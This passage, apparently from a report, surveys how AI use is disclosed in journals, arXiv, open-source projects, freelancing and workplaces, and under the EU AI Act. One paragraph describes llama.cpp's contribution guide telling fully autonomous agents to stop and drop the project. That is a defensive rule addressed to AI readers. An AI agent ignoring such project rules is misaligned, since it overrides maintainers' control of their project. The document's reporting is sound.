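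False alarms may also be more common for some authors than for others. He and Bu warn that detection methods can misclassify formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, as AI text. If the false-alarm rate for one group of authors were 5% instead of 1%, and AI had written 2% of their papers, only 27% of the flags in that group would be correct. He and Bu can still use such methods to follow trends across thousands of papers because, unlike an editor considering a retraction, they don't have to decide whether any particular author used AI.

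Even when a detector correctly flags text as AI-generated, the author may have done nothing wrong. He and Bu found that, among journals that state which uses they allow, nearly all permit AI help with writing and editing. Detectors also can't identify an AI-generated proof that a mathematician has rewritten in their own words. Staiman advises publishers not to buy detectors, partly because they encourage the idea that using AI for writing is forbidden.

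Some journals have decided against using AI detectors. One hosted by Université Paris Cité explains in *Use of Artificial Intelligence* that it won't try to detect AI and will rely on responsible disclosure. BJPS forbids its referees and editors to share manuscripts with AI tools, including the detector Pangram, to protect authors' confidentiality. It therefore has very limited means of enforcing its policy on AI use, which is one of the strictest. Another option, given in the Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*, is for journals to ask authors who use AI for their prompts and outputs. This helps journals examine a disclosed use but not find a hidden one.

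### Penalties for unchecked work

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review, avoids some of these problems by punishing carelessness instead of AI use. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what an LLM generated. The evidence could be references to papers that don't exist, or a leftover chatbot remark offering to make further changes. Research Information quotes Dietterich as saying that in such a case "we can't trust anything in the paper". Disclosing AI use doesn't protect an author who leaves in a false reference from the ban, and authors who check everything don't risk it by not disclosing.

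arXiv does use a detection algorithm, but to find papers that deserve a closer look, and readers can also file complaints. Dietterich said that banned authors would afterwards have to get each paper accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting it. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a more flexible version to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can ask for reinstatement after the suspension, some of them must then submit peer-reviewed work, and the restriction typically ends after three such papers.

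Integrity experts liked the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. The volume of submissions is a problem. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. In October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap. The limit also affects productive researchers who check their work carefully.

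Nonexistent references are easier to prove than AI-written prose, and audits have found many of them. Aaron Tay, of Singapore Management University's library, summarises several from 2026. One found that the share of biomedical papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Another found nearly 300 papers with a hallucinated citation at three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at a single conference in 2025. A third found invalid or fabricated citations in about 1% of 56,381 papers from leading venues in AI, machine learning and computer security.

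Software can look up references in public databases, but a person still has to examine the ones it flags. Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools through such a checker. It marked seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real works with faulty catalogue entries, such as a missing identifier or an altered title. Because the search tools almost never invent references, nearly every flag was bound to be a false alarm. Detectors of AI-written text have the same problem when few papers are AI-written. A database search also can't show whether a real reference supports the claim it is cited for.

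Journals usually act after publication, when the remedy is a correction or a retraction. Springer Nature retracted a machine-learning book after it couldn't verify 25 of the 46 references, and an article in which 12 of 14 references reportedly didn't exist. Conferences face the same problem once they have accepted a paper. In January 2026 Kyunghyun Cho, an author at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, checked problems in a paper after a report by GPTZero, which sells detectors and so had a commercial interest in publicising such problems. Cho posted an explanation on the conference's public review site and notified the programme chairs, which is roughly what an accountable author should do.

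Penalties are harder to apply fairly when a paper has many authors. arXiv typically holds all of them responsible, including those who didn't use the chatbot, if they consented to being listed. This is consistent with the ICMJE rule that each author answers for the whole paper. arXiv treats adding a colleague's name without permission as serious misconduct and would generally refer it to the institutions involved. If one member of a collaboration of thousands of physicists posted a bad paper, arXiv would leave the collaboration to find and discipline that person. arXiv might also suspend that member, but it wouldn't suspend the whole collaboration.

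## Disclosing AI use in software

Most journals rely on authors to write a sentence or two about AI use after the work is finished. Software projects can collect the same information during the work, because version control tools store a name and a message with every change to the code. Some AI coding tools add their names automatically, but programmers can delete those names, and at least one well-known project requires them to.

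### Commits, trailers and signatures

Suppose Jane Smith, a volunteer, fixes a crash in an open-source program, meaning one whose code anyone may read, reuse and try to improve. Smith saves the fix as a *commit*, a set of changes stored with a message describing them. Smith then opens a *pull request*, which asks the project's maintainers to add the commit to the official code. (Linux developers email their changes to each other instead, and call them patches.) The commit message might read:

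> Fix crash when the settings file is empty
>
> Assisted-by: LLM
>
> Signed-off-by: Jane Smith

The last two lines are *trailers*, labelled lines at the end of a commit message that both people and software can read. Assisted-by acknowledges help from a tool. Another common trailer, Co-authored-by, names a second author. Programmers used it for human colleagues long before it began to list *coding agents*, AI systems that edit files and run tests with little human input.

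Smith accepts the *Developer Certificate of Origin* (DCO) by adding the Signed-off-by line. The DCO is a short statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. It covers where the code came from, not whether it works.

AI makes that promise harder to keep because models sometimes reproduce code from their training data almost word for word, and Smith has no practical way to rule this out. The signature still gives the project a person to ask, and a disclosure would help it find the affected commits if copied code later became a legal problem.

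### What projects ask for

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, looked for AI policies in the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They found 245 and added 36 from other well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281.

| What the policy does | Share of 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code contributions | 83.3% |
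| Forbids AI in code contributions | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code | 67.3% |
| Requires disclosure of AI use | 48.8% |
| States that disclosure is not required | 4.6% |
| Makes the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |
| Forbids AI in comments and discussions | 27.8% |

The figure for accountability looks low because the other policies don't mention it. None of them releases contributors from it. The policies are also very new. Of 92 separate AI policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked over time, 84 dated from 2026, and about half had already changed.

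*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, found that 78% allowed AI. The later study's figure of 83.3% is weak evidence that projects are becoming more welcoming to AI, because that study included less popular projects and used different categories.

Projects that require disclosure differ on where it should go and what it should say. Most of those that name a place want it in the pull request description, and fewer want it in the commit message. Some ask for the name of the tool, while others ask how the contributor used it. Many require disclosure only for "significant" or "substantial" use. Godot, a game engine project, presumes that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial unless someone shows otherwise. This spares people a lot of paperwork, but even a one-line change can introduce a security hole.

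ClickHouse, a database project, doesn't require any disclosure of AI use. Its policy compares AI to "an IDE, an OS, or a keyboard" (an IDE is a program for writing code). The comparison is reasonable if the only question is who is responsible for the code. But unlike a keyboard, AI can invent a function that its user has never read, and a reviewer might want to know when that has happened.

### Linux, PicoClaw and Requests

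The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has changed its rule on disclosing AI use twice in a few months. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the original rule came from a meeting of maintainers in late 2025 and shipped with Linux 7.0. The rule was that contributors should add an Assisted-by trailer naming the AI tool and model version, to track "the evolving role of AI in the development process".

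In July 2026 the developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing the model's name in the trailer with "LLM", arguing that naming the model gave companies free advertising and gave maintainers little information. Another developer, Jeff Layton, wanted to abolish the trailer, arguing that not everyone followed the rule, that the trailer advertised AI companies, and that it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information (quoted in Pinchart, 2026). Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, answered that the project should get people to follow the rule. He added that contributors could make up a name, since all he wanted was the "signal" that someone had used an LLM (quoted in Koolstra, 2026). Corbet (2026), who circulated Brauner's proposal for comment, said that at least one maintainer was already removing the trailers from patches before applying them.

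The kernel project adopted the shorter trailer and then, in October, decided to drop the requirement. Slashdot's headline, *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), slightly overstates the change, because maintainers still want to know how a patch was created, according to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). They agreed that this information belongs in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, rather than in the permanent changelog. Reviewers would learn about AI use when they need to, but someone reading the code's history years later would have to search old emails.

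The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code and still take full responsibility for the contribution.

The blog LPAR objects that nobody will be able to tell whether an LLM introduced a defect. It also argues that Linux's licence will become unenforceable in the United States, because AI output has no copyright there and developers won't be able to show which parts humans wrote. The point about defects is good, but the legal argument seems weaker, because the trailer never identified which lines a model had written and the kernel contains decades of code from before LLMs existed.

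PicoClaw's maintainers, who built much of their own project with AI, require every pull request to declare one of three levels:

- *Fully AI-generated*: AI wrote the code, and the contributor reviewed and validated it.
- *Mostly AI-generated*: AI produced a draft, and the contributor changed it significantly.
- *Mostly human-written*: the contributor led, and AI offered suggestions or nothing at all.

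The levels show reviewers how much of the code a person has worked through, which helps them decide where to look most closely. Because everyone has to choose a level, reviewers don't have to guess what a missing disclosure means, although someone who used no AI gets the same label as someone who took its suggestions. The boundaries between levels are also a matter of opinion. Kornia, a project with a similar scheme, promises not to punish anyone for choosing wrongly between "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated".

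Requests, a popular Python library for communicating with websites, lets contributors use LLMs but requires them to "remove any LLM co-author tags and take full ownership of every line". The rule seems meant to stop anyone from treating the model as a colleague who shares the blame. That makes sense for accountability, since a model can't answer questions about a bug, but it also removes information that a reviewer could have used.

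A project can require contributors to disclose AI use without crediting the tool as an author. RustPython, for example, forbids Co-authored-by for AI tools but requires Assisted-by. The Apache project Kafka accepts Co-authored-by, so contributors who disclose AI use the same way in every project will break some project's rules.

### What the counts of trailers measure

In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) analysed 14,300 commits from 7,393 GitHub repositories. In this sample, 95.2% of commits mentioned an AI tool, but only 29.5% explicitly credited one with generating or helping to write the code. Kraishan concludes that developers use AI widely and are strategically vague about it.

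The data don't really support this conclusion. Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools, so nearly all of them were bound to mention one. Most of the commits that gave no credit contained phrases such as "Adding Copilot support", which describes a feature of the program rather than how anyone wrote it. The search terms also seem to have included "cursor", which can mean either an AI coding tool or the blinking line in a text editor.

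The differences between tools are more informative.

| Tool mentioned | Commits | Explicitly credit AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3,740 | 80.5% |
| ChatGPT | 1,480 | 12.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,834 | 9.0% |
| Cursor | 1,687 | 8.6% |
| Tabnine | 691 | 1.3% |

Kraishan attributes the gap between Claude and Copilot to differences in user culture, but default settings are a simpler explanation. Some coding agents, including Claude Code, add a co-author trailer to the commit message unless the user changes a setting, whereas a tool that completes lines as someone types may add nothing. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its trailer with any text and that Cursor lets them turn its trailer off. In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, the default for naming Copilot as co-author changed in three consecutive releases. Each change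 could make disclosure appear to rise or fall even if developers' honesty stayed the same.

This also makes trends hard to interpret. In Kraishan's data, the share of commits explicitly crediting AI rose from 6.0% in July 2025 to 58.9% in September, then settled at around 40%. Developers' attitudes are unlikely to have changed that much in two months. The rise seems more likely to come from a shift towards tools that add the credit automatically, or from a quirk of the search.

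Kraishan also asked whether explicit credit attracts more scrutiny. Pull requests that gave it drew an average of 3.68 comments, compared with 3.05 for those that only mentioned a tool. About 38% of the comments in the first group contained questions, compared with 31% in the second. The number of formal reviews didn't differ significantly, and the tone was close to neutral in both groups. These results are mildly reassuring, but they don't show what would happen if developers disclosed AI use. That would require a comparison with similar AI-written changes whose developers didn't disclose it, and the "only mentioned" group consists largely of other kinds of changes.

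*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 quantum computing projects with eight mainstream scientific Python projects. From January to September 2026, the median quantum project had an AI disclosure on 0.43% of its pull requests, compared with 4.56% for the median mainstream project.

Quantum programmers may be no more secretive about AI use than mainstream programmers. All eight mainstream projects included a question about AI in their pull-request template, the form that contributors fill in, but only three of the 11 quantum projects did. Disclosure rates also varied more within each group than between the two. Hora and colleagues cite a study of 385 policies by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, which found that disclosure increased after projects adopted a policy. This finding and the higher disclosure rates at journals that ask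 authors directly suggest that people are more likely to disclose AI use when asked.

But a disclosure rate of 4.56% is very low. In a survey that Li and colleagues report, 715 of 917 respondents said they used AI for quantum computing tasks. Those tasks include reading papers, so the survey doesn't measure how many pull requests should have carried a disclosure, but the share is probably well above one in 20.

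A single person can also distort these rates. In one project, half of the commits in 2026 carried a disclosure, but one maintainer had written 1,107 of the 1,145 disclosing commits in the project's available history.

### Recognising agents without a signature

If people remove the trailers, maintainers might try to identify an agent from patterns in its pull requests. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents, using features such as commit message length and the density of code comments. It identified the right agent with an F1 score of 97.2%, a measure that combines the share of a classifier's identifications that are correct with the share of cases it finds. It did much worse on the rarest agent, finding only 57% of Claude Code's 458 pull requests.

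Ghaleb suggests that maintainers could use such models to flag undisclosed AI work. The test can't support that, because every pull request in the data came from an agent. The classifier could only label a pull request as the work of one of five agents, so it would have mislabeled any written entirely by a person.

Horikawa and colleagues ran the more relevant test. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, hid the agents' signatures and trained detectors to separate agents' commits from people's. The best detector on the full test set scored 0.859, where 0.5 is chance. It found about half of the agents' commits, but two-thirds of its flags were false alarms because only 5.9% of the commits in the test came from agents. Text detectors have the same problem when few papers are AI-written.

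The detectors relied mostly on the length of the agents' commit messages. In a typical repository, Claude Code's median commit message had 73 words, while the human median was 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, their main detector's score for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than chance. A developer could probably evade it by asking the agent for shorter messages. People's messages have also been getting longer, which makes agents' commits harder to detect.

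Detectors can also miss commits from new agents that were not in their training data. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data and kept the threshold that worked for the other agents, the main detector caught 0.5% of Claude Code's commits.

These results may overstate the number of false alarms. The study counted a commit as human if it had no recognised AI signature and didn't come from a known bot, so some of the commits it called human may have been written by agents. For the same reason, nobody can measure the error rate properly. Horikawa and colleagues seem right to conclude that detectors can help maintainers choose which commits to review first but can't replace a record made at the time.

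### Closing, banning and barring

Maintainers are often volunteers, and an agent can produce a large pull request in much less time than a person needs to review it. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures in the 281 policies:

| Countermeasure | Count | Share of countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Closing pull requests with little or no review | 91 | 48.4% |
| Banning or blocking users | 39 | 20.8% |
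| Barring fully autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% |
| Restricting new or outside contributors | 9 | 4.8% |
| Other measures, such as limits on open pull requests | 23 | 12.2% |

These are things that projects threaten to do, and the study didn't measure how often they do them or whether it helps.

Closing a pull request takes little effort and is easy to reverse. The database project rqlite may close anything that appears to be "AI slop", a common name for low-quality AI output, without comment. Bans harm contributors more, particularly when other projects adopt them. Ghostty, a terminal program, puts people who submit bad AI-generated work on a public "denouncement list" that other projects may use.

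A maintainer who acts on suspicion can be wrong. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said that AI had only autocompleted some code. The commits carried no agent's signature, and it isn't clear from the available evidence who was right. But a maintainer can reject 8,770 lines because nobody has time to read them, whether or not AI wrote them. A ban or a public denunciation should require better evidence, such as the contributor's failure to explain the code.

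Some measures apply no matter who wrote the code. Li and colleagues organise a yearly quantum hackathon at which volunteers fix problems in open-source projects. In 2026, they limited each participant to four open pull requests at a time. Even so, five of the ten maintainers who answered a survey reported more work than they had expected, compared with none of eight in 2023. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after the share of valid reports fell from above 15% to below 5%. The lead maintainer blamed both AI-generated reports and worse human ones. Ending the payments discouraged both kinds, but also removed a reward for the people who had found 87 real vulnerabilities since 2019.

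Many projects that welcome AI still refuse contributions from agents that work without supervision, because no person has checked the code or is ready to discuss it. Such a ban is hard to enforce when the agent uses a person's account. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, use their contribution guide to tell any fully autonomous agent to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. This works only if the agent reads the guide and complies. The Vitest project, which makes a tool for testing code, labels suspected agent contributions "maybe automated" and closes them after three days unless a person responds.

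## Disclosing AI use to employers, clients and readers

Many journals and software projects publish rules on disclosing AI use. Clients and employers often have no written rule, so the people who work for them have to guess what to disclose. Readers can rarely ask how someone produced a text, though European law now requires some publishers to tell them.

### What freelancers tell their clients

Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, studied people who find work through freelance platforms and the clients who hire them. They interviewed 41 freelancers and then surveyed 100 freelancers and 145 clients. Finally, they showed the clients' AI policies to another 100 freelancers and asked what each policy allowed.

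About 79% of freelancers used AI for their work, and 81% of clients encouraged it in some form. The interviewees had five ways of handling disclosure:

| Practice | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Disclose only if the client asks | 16 (39%) |
| Disclose, but stress that AI only played a supporting role | 9 (22%) |
| Decide case by case, for example by how sensitive the project is | 8 (20%) |
| Disclose everything at the start or on delivery | 5 (12%) |
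| Never disclose | 3 (7%) |

The most common practice was to disclose AI use only when asked, though fewer than half of interviewees did this. Unlike many researchers, most of the freelancers who kept quiet weren't afraid of a bad reaction. They thought AI was so ordinary that announcing it would be awkward, like telling a boss which email program they use. They also had a financial reason, since few clients seemed to object strongly to AI and using it let freelancers finish more jobs.

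Some freelancers also believed that their clients already knew. In the study, 63.5% thought that clients could spot AI use most of the time from the work alone. Clients were much less sure, rating their confidence at 3.11 out of 5. Nobody tested whether clients could do it, but the difference in beliefs is enough to cause misunderstandings. A client who hasn't noticed any AI use says nothing, and the freelancer takes the silence as what one interviewee called "a silent 'yes'".

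In the surveys, 53.8% of freelancers thought disclosure was unnecessary, compared with 40.7% of clients. About 26% of clients expected freelancers to raise the subject, but only 9% of freelancers said they would. Hwang and colleagues conclude that clients prefer proactive disclosure, which is a bit strong because roughly three-quarters of clients didn't expect it. A freelancer who doesn't disclose AI use will disappoint a minority of clients, but can't tell which ones.

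### "Minor" and "major" tasks

Many clients set a rule that allows AI either for minor tasks only or for major ones too, but freelancers and clients have disagreed about which tasks count as major.

| Task | Freelancers | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading and condensing text | Minor | Minor |
| Drafting emails | Minor | Major if the emails go to customers |
| Data analysis | Minor unless the data are sensitive | Major if analysis is central to the job |
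| Research | Often minor, especially as feedback on their own work | Major if it feeds into an important deliverable |
| Generating ideas | Minor to many, at least for early brainstorming | Major |

Freelancers seem to have judged a task by how routine it felt, while clients judged it by what depended on the result. So a freelancer could have a chatbot write 50 emails to a client's customers and sincerely believe this was a minor use of AI.

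Written policies didn't remove the confusion. Freelancers thought restrictive policies allowed more than the clients intended, and permissive ones less. Part of this pattern could come from uncertainty, since anyone who misreads a total ban can only overestimate what it allows. But freelancers also overestimated what was allowed under policies that permitted AI for minor tasks, which they could have misread in either direction. Some of the policies were also badly written. Several clients banned AI and then listed acceptable uses, and others told freelancers to use it with "common sense".

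Bans had a worse effect on disclosure. Clients who prohibited AI expected freelancers to report any violation, but freelancers often saw the ban as a reason to keep quiet, because disclosing would only prove their misconduct.

Hwang and colleagues recommend giving examples of permitted and forbidden uses, and asking for more disclosure when AI contributes more. A bicycle company that hires a freelancer to write a market report and some customer emails could turn this advice into a contract clause:

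Under one possible set of terms for a commissioned report, a contractor may use AI to correct or shorten text they have written without telling the client. They may also use it to find sources, analyse data or suggest ideas, but when they deliver the report they must tell the client which sections this affected and what they checked. They must ask the client in writing before using AI to draft customer emails or the report's recommendations, and they may not enter the client's customer data into any AI tool that the client has not approved in writing. A contractor who breaks these rules by mistake must tell the client within seven days of noticing. The client may ask them to redo that part, but will still pay for the rest.

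The clause lists specific tasks, so nobody has to decide whether an email counts as minor. Its last rule gives the freelancer a reason to own up, though a client who suspects deliberate deception would probably want an exception.

Hwang and colleagues also suggest requiring disclosure once AI has produced more than a set share of the deliverable. Such a rule would be easy to write into a contract but would miss important contributions. Under a 20% limit, the librarian would not have to disclose AI use in the memo, even though the chatbot played a large part in the plan.

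### Hidden use at work

Employees have more information than freelancers when deciding whether to disclose AI use, because they see how their managers treat colleagues who use it. Many employees seem to have kept their use quiet in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported on a survey in which about 74% of "underground" AI users didn't actively talk about their use or encourage others to use AI, while the other 26% would share it only if asked. The article attributed this to unclear rules, which left people unsure what their managers would think.

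Later surveys appear to contradict each other. Entrepreneur's *Employees Are Secretly Using This Hack to Do Less Work* cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 57% of employees said they had used AI at work without disclosing it. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, surveyed 1,006 American knowledge workers in April and May 2026, and nearly 80% said they were fully open about AI with their managers and peers.

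Both results could be accurate. Someone who once hid their AI use but now talks about it freely would belong to both groups. People may also call themselves open because they would admit to using AI in general, even if they don't disclose that a chatbot wrote a particular report. Neither survey compared employees' answers with what they had disclosed. Atlassian also has a commercial interest in presenting AI use at work as normal.

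Some employees hide their AI use because hiding it benefits them, not because they fear disapproval. *Entrepreneur* describes Noah Olson, a software engineer at a small roofing company in Ohio, who used AI for about half of his tasks over two years. He didn't tell his employer, and spent the time he saved on Reddit and YouTube. A clearer disclosure policy would do little to change this, since telling his employer would probably have brought him more work.

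Other employees exaggerate their use. Some companies count the *tokens*, or small units of text, that each person's AI tools process. According to The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*, staff learned to send chatbots pointless questions to look like heavy users, and Amazon scrapped an internal leaderboard that ranked employees by token use. Even when nobody inflates them, token counts are no better than word counts at showing what AI contributed.

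Requiring people to label AI-assisted work can also backfire. Thomas Prommer, an engineering executive at Adidas, told reporters that engineers there stopped using AI after attribution became mandatory, because they didn't want their best work "footnoted as 'cowritten by Claude'". Prommer thought it worked better to credit the outcome and ignore the tool. This account doesn't make clear whether the engineers stopped using AI or only stopped using it where the company could see.

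### When a manager credits the AI system

The Next Web also retells a Business Insider report about an employee called Aubrey, who spent more than a year on a project to speed up an expensive medical manufacturing process. Her manager asked her to present the project to senior leaders as though Claude had done it. She compromised by praising Claude while making clear that she had done most of the work. The manager interrupted and told the room that Aubrey had built it all in a minute with AI. Aubrey's next annual review was lukewarm, and the manager admitted that the presentation had counted against her.

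This is one employee's account and doesn't show how often this happens. But better disclosure by Aubrey would not have solved the problem, because she described her part and the manager contradicted her. A contribution record might have helped if the senior leaders had been willing to look at it. The manager may also have wanted to show the leaders an AI success, which would be a reason to leave Aubrey out.

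Deepak, an IT developer in India, had a similar experience, though no manager made a false statement. He began crediting his coding agents openly, and his managers came to assume that the agents had produced all of his good work. He thinks this stalled a promotion. Experiments on pay and trust suggest that his worry is realistic. WorldatWork, an association for people who manage pay and benefits, has published advice that employers should specify exactly how staff should disclose AI use and teach leaders about their own biases. Teaching leaders about their biases seems more important in cases like these, since Deepak's managers already knew that he used AI.

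### What co-workers want to know

Colleagues who receive AI-assisted work have different interests from the managers who evaluate it. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534. In one open question, they asked respondents what they considered good or bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches them. About 990 people answered, and many raised more than one point.

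| What respondents expected or objected to | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Read and verify the work before sharing it | 63.6% |
| Understand it well enough to judge it and answer for it | 21.8% |
| Don't leave the recipient to do the checking or editing | 18.9% |
| Say that AI was used, and how much | 11.9% |
| Don't use AI for personal messages or to profile colleagues | 5.9% |
| Say what was checked | 4.8% |
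| No special disclosure is needed, or not using AI is the real lapse | 5.0% |

These figures count what respondents mentioned unprompted, so the 88% who didn't mention disclosure may still care about it. Asking about it directly would probably have produced a much higher number. Microsoft also sells AI tools and expects its staff to be comfortable with them. Still, respondents were over five times as likely to mention checking as disclosure, which suggests that careless work bothers them more than undisclosed AI use.

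A disclosure can make matters worse if it passes the checking to someone else. One respondent hated receiving AI-generated documents with a note asking the reader to verify them, and felt that the sender was "subcontracting the work to ME!" Another was happy with a note in which the sender called something an AI-coded prototype, asked for an opinion and listed what they would validate next. Both senders admitted that the work was unfinished, but the second kept responsibility for finishing it.

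Some respondents thought that good AI-assisted work should show no trace of the tool. But if a colleague edits out every trace and doesn't mention using AI, the recipient can't tell whether anyone checked the facts. Choudhuri and colleagues propose attaching a short summary that names the accountable person and lists what AI contributed, who checked what and which questions remain open. This would be excessive for a two-line email, but it would suit a report that other people will use to make decisions.

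### Readers and writers disagree

A client or a co-worker can ask how someone did the work. Most readers of a published text can't, so they depend on writers to decide what is worth disclosing. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, tested whether the two groups agree. Each of 727 American adults considered one imaginary case of AI-assisted writing, as either its reader or its writer, and said whether disclosure was necessary. The text might be a job application, a tutorial or a story. The cases also varied in four ways:

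- whether the writer could have produced something similar without AI;
- how much effort the writer put in;
- whether the writer steered the AI system towards a definite plan or let it take the lead;
- whether the AI text went into the final version almost unchanged.

Writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of calling disclosure necessary. *Odds* compare the chance of a "yes" with the chance of a "no", so if 80% of readers said yes in a given situation, this result would imply that about 45% of writers did. The researchers assigned the roles at random, so the gap came from the role and not from differences between people who read a lot and people who write a lot.

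But the 79.7% figure applies when the writer let the AI system lead and all the other factors were also low. When the writer steered the system instead, writers' odds were only about 5% below readers' by the model's estimate. The gap narrowed mostly because readers then cared much less about disclosure. Fang and colleagues report that steering also made writers more inclined to disclose, but a rough calculation from their standard errors suggests that this increase could easily be due to chance. Readers and writers therefore disagree most about text for which AI took the lead, which is also the text readers most want to know about.

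People also thought disclosure was more necessary when the writer couldn't have managed without AI, and when the AI text was used nearly unchanged. Neither the writer's effort nor the kind of text made a clear difference. A writer who spends longer on prompts may deserve more credit, but the need to disclose AI use is apparently the same.

Fang and colleagues suggest that writers may claim too much of the result for themselves and so see less to disclose. An older finding, the *AI ghostwriter effect*, shows that this can't be the whole explanation. In experiments that Draxler and colleagues published in 2024, people who didn't feel they owned an AI-generated text still declared themselves its author. They were also less likely to acknowledge help from AI than from another person. Journals now require writers to leave AI off the byline, but readers lose out when the writer doesn't mention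 the AI system anywhere else either.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires deployers to label certain AI-generated or AI-altered text. A deployer is usually an organisation that uses an AI system, such as a newspaper, and may not be the company that built it. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm.

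Article 50's text rule covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets public interest broadly to include politics, public services, health, consumer safety and many economic or scientific developments. The rule covers an AI-written summary of a news story about a town council, but not a fantasy novel. It also excludes documents that stay inside a company, because they aren't "published", and a consultant's compliance advice to a client. Most employers and clients therefore get no help from the rule and have to rely on contracts and workplace policies.

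Even covered text needs no label if a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised real control over it, provided that a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the Commission's standard for review, the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, including at least checking the facts. Correcting the grammar doesn't count, nor does a review by another AI system. By this standard, a publisher couldn't have used the exception for a book like Rosenbaum's if nobody had checked the quotations.

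The exception for editorial review applies only to text. A newspaper that publishes a realistic AI-generated picture of a real politician at an event that never happened must label the picture, even if an editor has reviewed it carefully.

Suppose the librarian works in an EU country and the council posts the memo about Sunday opening online for residents to read. Because the memo is about a public service, the rule in Article 50 could apply to any AI text left in it. The memo needs no label if someone who understands the library's budget checks the proposal and the council takes editorial responsibility. Residents then wouldn't learn that a chatbot had suggested the six-month trial. Even a label might not tell them, because Article 50 covers generated text, not the source of the ideas.

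Under the exception, readers don't learn that AI was involved, but someone competent is supposed to have checked the text, and there is someone to complain to if it is wrong. This seems a good exchange for accuracy, since a label warns readers about errors without removing any. The Microsoft employees' answers also suggest that people care a lot about checking. But readers may want to know about AI use for other reasons. For example, they may want to know whether a columnist thought of an argument, and an editor's check doesn't tell them that. In a survey by Trusting News that Fang and colleagues cite, 93.8% of more than 6,000 news readers wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI.

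Readers also can't tell whether a publisher has met the conditions. An article without a label may be human-written, AI-written and properly reviewed, or AI-written and illegally unlabelled. The Commission says the responsible party's name and contact details should be easy to find, but it allows publishers to put them in a website's terms and conditions. The responsible party can be a company, so no individual has to be named.

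The exception for reviewed text may also change what a label means. Publishers who expect a label to reduce readers' trust have a strong reason to review their text so they can leave the label off. If most of them do, labels will appear mainly on text that nobody has checked, and readers may learn to treat them as a warning. That warning would be useful, but unfair to publishers that review their AI-assisted articles and label them anyway.

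Publishers also need to know if anyone uses AI to change a text after they approve it, because the exception no longer applies if the change is substantive. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, advises companies to review their contracts with creative agencies and journalists for this reason. A freelance journalist might ask a chatbot to shorten an approved article and consider this minor editing. If the shorter version drops an important qualification, the publisher may have to label the article or review it again, but the editor won't know this unless the journalist mentions the chatbot.

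## Judging work once AI use is known

Publishers have good evidence for worrying that an AI label will reduce readers' trust. An *AI penalty* is the drop in trust, credit or pay that a person suffers when others learn that they used AI, and experiments have found one among readers, students, investors and people setting pay. Whether the penalty is a mistake depends on whether people are judging the quality of the work, the person's skill, or what the person deserves. Someone who has just read a story learns little about its quality from finding out that the author used AI. They learn quite a lot about how well the author writes unaided, and something about what the author deserves, though they would learn more about that from a description of what the author did.

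### How good the work is

For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. Participants rated a poem or a short piece of prose, and the researchers varied what they said about the author but not the text. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2% when people believed AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Describing the piece as a collaboration between a person and an AI model didn't reliably reduce the penalty. In one experiment, a false AI label also lowered the ratings of stories that had won a writing competition between 2018 and 2022.

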